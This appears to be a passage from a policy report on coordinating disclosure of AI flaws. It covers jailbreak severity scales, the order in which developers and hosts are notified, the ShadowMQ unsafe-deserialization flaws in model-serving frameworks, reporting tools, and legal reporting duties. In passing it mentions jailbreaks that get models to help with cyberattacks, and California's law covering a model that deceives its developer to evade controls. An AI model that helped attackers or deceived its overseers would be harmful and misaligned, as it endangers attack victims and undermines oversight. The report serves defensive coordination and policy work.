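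The emphasis on experts could also cause graders to miss some risks. The draft gives the top score to jailbreaks that speed up the work of experienced attackers, rather than those that help only novices. Experts can do more damage individually, but there are far more novices, and a jailbreak that made thousands of them moderately competent could do more harm in total. According to Mitchell's account, the draft does count a material reduction in the expertise an attack requires as a gain, so helping novices still matters. It is unclear how graders should weigh a small gain for many people against a large gain for a few.

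The scale covers only cyber misuse. Its axes could probably apply to chemical or biological weapons, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. Graders can run a computer attack on a test machine to see whether it works, but they cannot safely make a weapon to check a model's instructions. They would have to rely on specialists' judgment or experiments with harmless substitutes. Bias, unreliable answers and most of the other flaws that Coordinated Flaw Disclosure discusses would need different axes, since they often involve no attacker.

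### Developers grading their own models

The developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak of its own model is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to grade leniently, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Many grade by rubrics that finders cannot see, and a finding that one company rates as most severe may barely interest another company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide on their own when to fix the flaws.

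Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw on their own experience and an argument about incentives, but they don't count how often developers have rated flaws too low. They also find jailbreaks themselves, which gives them the opposite incentive, since a higher rating can bring finders more money and prestige. But when developers rate flaws in their own models, finders can only argue for a rating, so the developer's bias has more effect on the result.

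They support CJS and want other developers to work on it and extend it to other catastrophic risks. A public scale makes lenient grading easier to spot. Its main protection is the rule against lowering a level, but this rule protects less than it appears to because the developer also chooses the four scores that determine the level. A developer that wants a low rating can conclude that other tools offer comparable help and set capability gain to zero, which ends the scoring. Outsiders can check that judgment only if the developer names the tools and describes the comparison.

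Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose that finders be able to appeal to an independent expert, much as Cattell and colleagues propose for model flaws in general. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a third-party organisation to grade all reports, with outside specialists checking the most serious outputs. The appeals process seems the better first step, since a developer could adopt it without waiting for its competitors and most cases would not need a second opinion. The expert would still need access to the model and the disputed outputs, which developers may be reluctant to give.

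Control of the scale is also in dispute. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* (2026) describes Anthropic as trying to set rules that the whole industry may have to follow. Resilient Cyber thinks developers can reasonably write the first draft, but expects a scale they own to lack credibility. It also warns that if every developer and regulator has its own scale, customers will have to translate between them. Anthropic called its text an early draft and asked academia, industry, civil society and governments for criticism.

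### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari in *Explained* (2026), it is meant to be a common method for measuring how seriously a jailbreak bypasses a model's cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the framework as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but reports no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it.

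The Forum's framework has nearly the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery as likelihood. It then adds the scores for the two groups to reach a rating from low to critical. A technique gets the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes privileged access, specialised infrastructure or a lot of computing power.

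The most important change is that capability gain sets a maximum for the rating as well as a minimum in the Forum's version. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a very small capability gain can still get full scores for breadth, ease and discoverability, which could raise its rating. The maximum prevents a popular but nearly useless jailbreak from outranking a dangerous one that few people know about.

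The Forum also cautions that a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0, the lowest score, can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. For example, a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little to the services that criminals can already buy, but its developer still has good reason to block the request.

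If developers adopt the framework, outsiders could compare two companies' scores for the same technique and ask about any difference. But the Forum's members include the companies whose models it would rate, so a common scale alone does not resolve the objection to self-grading. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

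## Who has to be told, and in what order

A severity rating helps the vendor that receives a report decide how quickly to act, but many other companies may have to act too. Several cloud providers may run the same model weights, and dozens of models may depend on the same serving library. Somebody has to work out who else has the flaw and warn them, preferably before attackers find it.

### What each party can do

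How early a party should hear about a flaw depends mainly on what that party can do about it. Some can remove the flaw, some can only block its effects, and others can only watch for harm. The same company can fall into different groups depending on which layer contains the flaw.

| Party | Flaw in the model's weights | Flaw in a shared serving library |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Fixes it, usually by retraining | Installs the fix on its own service |
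| Host | Adds a filter, restricts access or withdraws the model | Installs the fix; until then, limits network access |
| Library maintainers | No role | Write the fix |
| Company that tuned the model or built a product on it | Adds protection in its own application; later moves to the repaired model | Updates any copy it runs itself |
| Site that distributes open weights | Warns users or removes the file | Usually no role |
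| Customer that only uses the service | Watches for harm | Watches for harm and checks its logs |
| Coordinator | Finds and contacts other affected developers and hosts | Finds and contacts other affected projects |

Every host needs to know about the flaw, including those the finder never tested, because each runs its own filters and keeps its own logs. The developer often can't see the traffic on a host's platform, so only the host can check whether someone has already used a jailbreak there. Companies that built a product on the model know which private data and tools they connected to it, and therefore how much damage a flaw could do.

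Ordinary customers can stop sending the service sensitive data, and some have legal duties of their own to notify regulators. A site that distributes open weights can put a warning on the download page, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

### The order of notice

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) classify companies by their place in the supply chain. An upstream vendor supplies a component, and a downstream vendor builds it into a product. Peer vendors are at the same level because they use the same component or independently implement the same technology. A model developer is therefore upstream of its hosts, the hosts are one another's peers, and the maintainers of a serving library are upstream of all of them.

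The basic sequence adds two steps to ordinary disclosure by a single vendor. When the vendor fixes the problem, it informs upstream and downstream companies, while defenders such as makers of security products prepare ways to detect attacks. FIRST sets no number of days for these steps, but it wants vendors to agree on a schedule with downstream companies before publication, with enough time for those companies to pass the fix on. If several coordinators work on a case, one should lead, because confusion among them can cause one to publish too early.

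The sequence fails if a vendor doesn't know who uses its component, or if a finder tells one vendor and overlooks the others. FIRST advises a vendor in that position to pass the report to the component's maintainers or to a coordinator. It cites httpoxy, a flaw in the way many web servers passed requests to other programs, as an example of what happens otherwise. People found the flaw in 2001 and rediscovered it repeatedly, but nobody checked the other implementations until attackers were using it in 2016. The investigation that followed produced 14 CVE identifiers.

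Telling more companies protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the chance that at least one of *n* companies leaks it is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is about 8% for four companies and 55% for forty.

Whether telling one more company is worth that risk depends partly on the company's size. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of rediscovery, attackers have a 26% chance of finding a flaw on their own during a 30-day embargo, and that telling one more host adds a 2% chance of a leak but lets the host protect its customers immediately. If the host has a share *s* of all affected customers, telling it changes the expected share exposed to attack from 0.26 to (1 − *s*)(0.26 + 0.74 × 0.02), which is lower if *s* is above about 5%. On these numbers, the developer should tell a host with a third of the customers,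 but not an individual customer who makes up a thousandth of the total.

The calculation assumes that each host's filter works and protects that host's own customers. This is reasonable for a flaw that lets attackers steal tenants' data, but wrong for a jailbreak that helps someone write malware, because the victims are mostly outside the service and the attacker can use any host that hasn't added a filter yet. Protecting three services out of four may achieve very little, so the developer has good reason to tell all the hosts at about the same time.

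A 2015 working-group draft from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observed that fast vendors in an embargo may feel obliged to wait for the slowest, because they fear exclusion from the next embargo if they protect their own users early. OpenBSD, an operating system project, would not wait for embargoes. FIRST suggests that groups could expel members that leak. This is a sensible deterrent, but it could worsen the fear of exclusion if members disagree about whether an early fix counts as a leak.

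One compromise is to announce that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. On 28 April 2016 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that they would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Users had five days to find their affected systems and schedule staff to install the update. FIRST recommends that such a notice contain at most the product, the worst possible impact and the date, and give no hint of how to exploit the flaw. This works well for large groups of customers who must act on the day of release but cannot help before then.

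### An invented case: one model on four services

Suppose a developer sells a language model through its own service and through three cloud hosts, A, B and C. The weights are closed, and customers of A and B have fine-tuned 200 copies. A finder discovers a jailbreak that gets the model to help with cyberattacks. It succeeds in 14 of 40 new conversations on the developer's service and 11 of 40 on host A.

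The similar results on two services suggest that the weakness is in the weights, so the finder reports it to the developer on day 0 and lists the services tested. Host A could add a filter, but the developer can first establish what the filter needs to block. If the jailbreak had worked only on A, the finder would have told A instead, because the cause would probably be in A's safeguards or settings. If it had also worked on a competitor's model, the competitor would be a peer vendor and should also hear on day 0, from the finder or through a coordinator.

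By day 4 the developer has validated the report. It tells the security teams of all three hosts on the same day and sends them enough samples to test a filter. Contracts between a developer and its hosts may limit what they can share, which can delay this step. Each host adds the filter, checks that it works, and searches its logs for earlier use of the jailbreak. A and B also apply the filter to the 200 tuned copies, which lets them protect those customers before telling them about the flaw.

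On day 30 the developer has a retrained model ready and gives it to the hosts so that all four services can switch together. The tuned copies don't get this fix automatically. If the customers used the low-rank method, each adapter *BA* was trained to work with the old weights. Combining it with the new weights *W*′ gives *W*′ + *BA*, a model nobody has trained or tested. It might work, but it might perform badly or weaken the new refusal training. Customers would normally have to tune the new model again.

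A and B therefore write to these customers on day 30. They say that the developer has updated the model for security reasons and give the date when the old version will close, but they leave out the jailbreak. With 200 recipients, the hosts should assume somebody will forward the message.

The developer, the hosts and the finder publish on day 45. Their advisories list the affected version, the dates each service added the filter and the new model, and any evidence that attackers used the jailbreak. Customers who only use the service learn about the jailbreak for the first time. They had nothing to install, but they can now check their records for misuse. The hosts keep the filter in front of any tuned copies that customers have not replaced.

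If the weights had been open, the developer could still have warned the main distribution site and the largest hosts privately. It would not have known who most of the other people running the model were, so it could have reached them only through publication. They would have learned of the jailbreak on the same day as potential attackers.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many projects

The order of notification is harder to plan when projects have copied code from one another, as in the flaws that the security company Oligo calls ShadowMQ. Several frameworks for serving AI models used the Python library pyzmq to pass messages between their processes. The function they used to receive messages decodes them with pickle, a format that can contain executable instructions. The frameworks accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them, so an attacker who could reach the connection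 could run code on the server.

According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, Oligo first reported a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models, to Meta on 29 September 2024. Meta began to assess it the next day, released a fix on 10 October and issued a CVE identifier on 24 October. Meta scored the flaw 6.3 (medium), but the security company Snyk scored it 9.3 (critical). Companies that set their repair schedule by Meta's score would have treated the update as much less urgent than those that used Snyk's.

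The maintainer of pyzmq agreed that the function was unsafe with untrusted data, but said that Meta had chosen to use it on an open connection. The project then added a clear warning and safer examples to its documentation. This may stop new projects from making the mistake, but it did not change existing code.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in other frameworks. The affected file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM; both are open-source frameworks. Modular had borrowed code from both for its Max Server. Oligo published the whole series in November 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported on it that month.

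| Project | Response to the flaw | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a safer format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unrepaired and relied on a newer one | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that messages are authentic | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safer format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | Still open at publication |
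| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | No fix | Still open at publication |

Oligo Security lists vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, but according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because the change would have been too invasive. They had already turned that engine off by default, and the flaw affected only installations that spread a model across several machines. Anyone still running the old engine across several machines had to keep it on a secure network.

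Meta's fix was public about seven months before vLLM and NVIDIA dealt with the same flaw in their own code. FIRST warns that publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other vendors' products, and here an attacker could have taken the function name from Meta's change and searched public code for it. Oligo reports no such attacks. It gives the dates of the later fixes but not the dates when it told those projects about the flaw, so outsiders can't tell how long each project took to respond.

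A coordinator could have run that search in October 2024 and contacted every affected project before Meta released its fix. This would have delayed a repair that took Meta only 11 days, and the slowest projects might have held up the rest for months. But even a short delay would have let the other maintainers start work before the pattern became public. Copied code makes this kind of search necessary because the usual dependency records don't show when one project has pasted in another's file.

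The companies that ran these frameworks also needed a warning, because they could protect themselves by closing off network access. SGLang's published list of adopters includes the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle clouds. Being on the list does not prove that a provider used the vulnerable feature or exposed it to outsiders. But Oligo found thousands of connections of this general type open to the internet, and some clearly belonged to AI services in production.

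SGLang continued to have similar flaws in 2026. In March the CERT Coordination Center published a note on three cases of unsafe pickle use there, which version 0.5.10 fixed. It later published three more SGLang flaws, at least one of them of the same kind, after the maintainers did not respond and no patch was available. The same thing happened in July, when the centre published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). The maintainers had begun to replace pickle, but the unsafe setting was still on by default. Because a coordinator has no power to make volunteers write a patch, the centre could only warn users and advise them to change the setting and restrict network access.

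### Proposals for a shared reporting channel

A finder who has to contact ten companies separately may give up after one. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors that proposes a standard report and a central organisation to distribute it. The report would identify the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. If the flaw is unwanted model output, the report should also state how often that output appears in response to relevant prompts.

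The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected data suppliers, developers, hosts, application makers, distribution sites and government agencies. It would also set a confidentiality period for sensitive flaws and consider requests to extend it. The report would become public when that period ended. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) reported in April that the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners.

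The centre would relieve finders of much of the work, but it would need to know which companies use each model. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that this is difficult, because companies often build models into products without telling the public. Developers and hosts have customer lists that could fill some of the gaps, though they may not want to share them with an outside body. A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers.

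### FLARE-AI

Several of the same people have since built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. Before designing it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (MITRE's). Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

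The figure of eight may give too favourable an impression, because coordinating with another body does not necessarily mean telling competitors about a flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with one another, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness.

Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including seven AI companies, CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. Developers particularly wanted to know how the finder had reached the model, since the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts of other companies' models, are not on the list of organisations and apparently had no direct part in the design,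 though both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which sent one participant.

The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that fit the case. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the form creates a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected product. The finder decides who gets the report. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids the main security problem of a central archive.

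One possible recipient is CERT/CC, which gets its copy through VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC reviews the report and, if warranted, arranges disclosure with the affected companies, so the finder doesn't need to identify every vendor. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI will also connect to CISA's successor to VINCE.

Sending one report to everybody can skip the order that FIRST recommends. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases that seem relevant. Some of these databases are public, so a finder who accepts every suggestion on day 0 could reveal a flaw before anyone has validated it. For a dangerous jailbreak, the finder should start with the developer and a coordinator and send the report to public databases only after the fix.

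So far FLARE-AI is a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). For the rest, it produces a list of recipients and a file that the finder can download and send. This may still save finders some time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a dozen separate forms could take a day or more. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

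### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Large developers also have a private channel. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued early on that developers need a way to disclose significant risks to each other, and described a pilot with other AI companies. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement includes three large cloud providers that host other companies' models, as well as the developers of many of those models.

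Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and about threats, such as possible attackers and their methods. They also share information about model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing between companies as voluntary.

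The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safety and security. Outsiders can check who belongs to the Forum and what the agreement is meant to cover, but they can't verify these results because they can't see which flaws a member shared, how soon it shared them, or whether another member changed its model in response. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but the Forum could publish yearly totals and the median time members take to notify the others after receiving a report without revealing anything useful to attackers.

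The agreement also leaves out developers that may have the same flaws. Mistral and xAI, for example, added protections against Whisper Leak, but neither is among the six members. So a finder who reports a jailbreak to one member can't assume that every affected developer will hear about it, and should contact the others directly or ask a coordinator to do so.

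## Legal duties to notify governments and regulators

Most cybersecurity and AI laws require a company to notify the authorities after an incident, or once attackers are using a flaw. Companies usually have no duty to report a flaw that a researcher has disclosed to them privately and nobody has exploited, however severe it is. China is the main exception, because its rules give vendors two days to report any vulnerability they learn about in their products. The government therefore learns of unfixed flaws during the embargo, possibly before any attacker knows about them.

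### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act applies (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). They also cover products already on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

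Article 14 requires notice of two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's good-faith test therefore doesn't count. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an intrusion that lets someone insert malicious code into an update.

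The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. Clewline's *Article 14 Vulnerability Reporting* notes that the reporting period starts when the manufacturer itself becomes aware, so keeping the flaw out of the news does not postpone the deadline. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

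Each notice goes simultaneously to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). Manufacturers file it once, on a platform that ENISA runs. That CSIRT normally forwards the notice to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases, it can delay forwarding the notice on cybersecurity grounds, which the European Commission specified further in December 2025. An ongoing coordinated disclosure can be one such ground, so the law leaves some room for an embargo.

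The Act covers only part of a cloud AI service. It treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Cloud services that don't fit this description fall under the NIS2 Directive. A software kit that customers download to use a tuning platform is probably a product, but a tuning service they reach only through a website probably isn't. The Vertex AI upload flaw was in a downloadable kit of this kind. Even if Unit 42 had found the flaw after September 2026, Google would not have had to report it under Article 14 unless an attacker had used it.

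The Act also covers open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that support software without selling it. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), their reporting duty covers only events in products they help develop. The duty starts later than the manufacturers', in December 2027, when the Act's article on stewards begins to apply. It will matter for cloud AI because much of the software used to serve models comes from open-source projects.

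### NIS2 for cloud services

The NIS2 Directive applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers, and some smaller ones, through each member state's national law. A large provider is normally regulated by the country where it has its main EU establishment. Article 23 requires it to notify that country's CSIRT or regulator of any significant incident. The early warning is due within 24 hours, the notification within 72 hours and the final report a month after the notification.

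An implementing regulation of October 2024 defines "significant" for cloud services. A complete outage of more than 30 minutes qualifies. So does any compromise of the service's data through suspected malicious action, however few customers it affects. An accidental compromise qualifies only if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. Vertex AI sent some customers other people's answers in September 2025, but Google described the number of misrouted answers as limited, so the fault may have stayed below the threshold.

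An incident can also qualify under more general tests, including a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or the theft of the provider's own trade secrets. If the stolen data include personal information, EU data protection law requires the provider to notify the privacy regulator separately within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A provider that only processes the data for a customer must instead tell the customer, who then notifies the regulator.

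### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

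This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including a separate incident-reporting duty, to December 2027 and August 2028. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers that sign its safety chapter promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention it. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident until someone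 uses them to cause harm.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

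The law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Stealing or altering a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The term also covers a loss of control over the model that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. A cloud provider that only hosts other companies' models has no duty under the law.

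New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 aligned most of its definitions with California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Developers report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The United States has no equivalent federal duty in force. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only after the agency publishes its final rules. CISA missed its deadlines of October 2025 and May 2026 and then set a target of September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The law concerns incidents, so it would not require companies to report an unexploited flaw either.

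### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products have applied to companies that supply hardware or software in China. Within two days of learning of a vulnerability in its own product, a supplier must report it to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The report includes the affected versions, the technical characteristics of the flaw and its likely impact. The deadline applies even if no one has exploited the flaw and no fix is ready.

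The rules also generally bar finders from publishing before the supplier has a remedy, and prohibit them from giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the supplier. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American cloud platform can therefore tell that provider, but not a coordinator or second provider outside China that may have the same flaw. This makes the multi-party disclosure that FIRST recommends much harder.

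The rules are less clear about what a cloud provider must do about flaws in its own servers. They separately require companies that operate networks to verify and repair vulnerabilities immediately, but do not require the same two-day report. Regulators may expect more than the text requires. In 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected library. The ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too, although the rules only encourage finders, as Alibaba Cloud was in this case, to report to the state.

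Since November 2025, separate rules have also required network operators in China to report sufficiently serious incidents, in most cases within four hours.

### The US order of June 2026 and Gold Eagle

The United States has chosen a voluntary system for flaws that nobody has exploited. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent participants from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent.

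The order describes this as "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It sets no deadline for them to report a flaw and no penalty for failing to do so. Under a separate voluntary arrangement in Section 3, developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

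The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, and the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. The government has not published a list of participants. Officials described them to CNN only as open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Anthropic has said it would take part. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*).

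Reports arrive through VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC hosts. Software sorts and ranks them before CERT/CC considers them for coordinated disclosure, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). It is unclear how VINCE and its CISA-run successor will divide this work. Gold Eagle replaces neither ordinary vulnerability disclosure nor incident reporting, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A provider that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle still has to meet its legal deadlines for reporting it elsewhere.

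Gold Eagle closely resembles what Brackett asked for when she criticised separate cloud reward programmes, but she wanted the Office of the National Cyber Director to lead it. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the two ISO standards on vulnerability disclosure and handling, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships for the job. She also doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, would rather the government rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships than create another body.

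Gold Eagle covers "software vulnerabilities", which clearly include a coding error in a tuning platform. It is less clear whether they include jailbreaks. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, US law defines a security vulnerability for CISA's purposes as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier arguably meets that definition, but the order doesn't mention jailbreaks, and a developer could reasonably read it as excluding them.

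Companies also have to consider whether their reports could be used against them. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits liability for sharing threat information and defensive measures. Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its version by early November. If the protection lapses, companies would have to rely on whatever terms Gold Eagle offers.

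### Three cases

Suppose a researcher proves, using only her own accounts, that a tuning job on a cloud platform can read another tenant's files. The provider finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has done the same. None of the European or American laws requires the provider to report the flaw, though it may voluntarily notify a CSIRT or Gold Eagle. In China, it would have to report the flaw within two days if the platform counts as a network product.

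The duty to report exploitation starts when a provider becomes aware of it, so whether a provider must report depends on its logs. A provider that deleted its logs after 30 days has no sign of earlier exploitation, and the laws treat it much like one that searched a full year of records and found nothing. A provider that keeps poor records is therefore less likely to have to report, although regulators can penalise poor security in other ways.

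In the second case, an attacker uses the same flaw to steal the weights of a model that the platform hosts for another company. If the host confirms the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its NIS2 early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The CRA's deadlines are the same if the flaw is in a covered product. If the model's developer has signed the EU code, it has five days to report the theft after learning of it. If the host waits until Thursday to tell the developer, the developer's report is due the following Tuesday.

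None of these laws clearly requires the host to tell the developer immediately. NIS2 requires providers to inform customers whose service an incident is likely to disrupt, but here the developer is the host's supplier. The developer is best placed to judge what a thief could do with the weights, so it would be wise to require notice within hours, not days, in its hosting contracts.

California's law would not require the developer to report the theft itself, because nobody has been hurt. New York's law probably won't either once it takes effect. This is hard to justify for a capable model, since the authorities could do most to limit the damage before the thief uses it. If someone later dies in an attack that the stolen model made possible, California's reporting deadline would start only when the developer discovered that connection.

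In the third case, a jailbreak works in 12 of 40 conversations, and the finder has told only the developer. It compromises no data and has harmed nobody, so it creates no duty to notify authorities in Europe, California or New York, even if the developer rates it critical. China's rules concern security vulnerabilities in products, and it is unclear whether they would cover this jailbreak. A company can still choose to tell a government, as Amazon did with Claude Fable 5.

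| Regime | Tuning flaw, no sign of exploitation | Weights stolen through the flaw | Jailbreak reported privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duty | Manufacturer, 24 hours, if the flaw is in a covered product | No duty |
| NIS2 | No duty | Cloud provider, 24 hours | No duty |
| AI Act and code | No duty | Developer that signed the code, 5 days | No duty |
| California SB 53 | No duty | Developer, 15 days, but only if injury or death results | No duty |
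| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No duty | Developer, 72 hours, probably on the same condition | No duty |
| China | Supplier, 2 days, if the platform is a network product | As for the flaw, plus an incident report if serious enough | Unclear |
| US clearinghouse | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, if accepted at all |

### Whether governments should know before there is a fix

Supporters of early notice argue that defenders who share information quickly can stop an attack from spreading. Thirty-five business associations made this argument to Congress in November 2026, when they asked for the long extension of the 2015 law. They wrote that speed depends on legal certainty, according to MeriTalk. The associations stand to benefit from the liability protection they requested, but attackers are moving faster. Cybersecurity Dive cites a Mandiant finding that patches arrive on average seven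 days after attackers can exploit a flaw.

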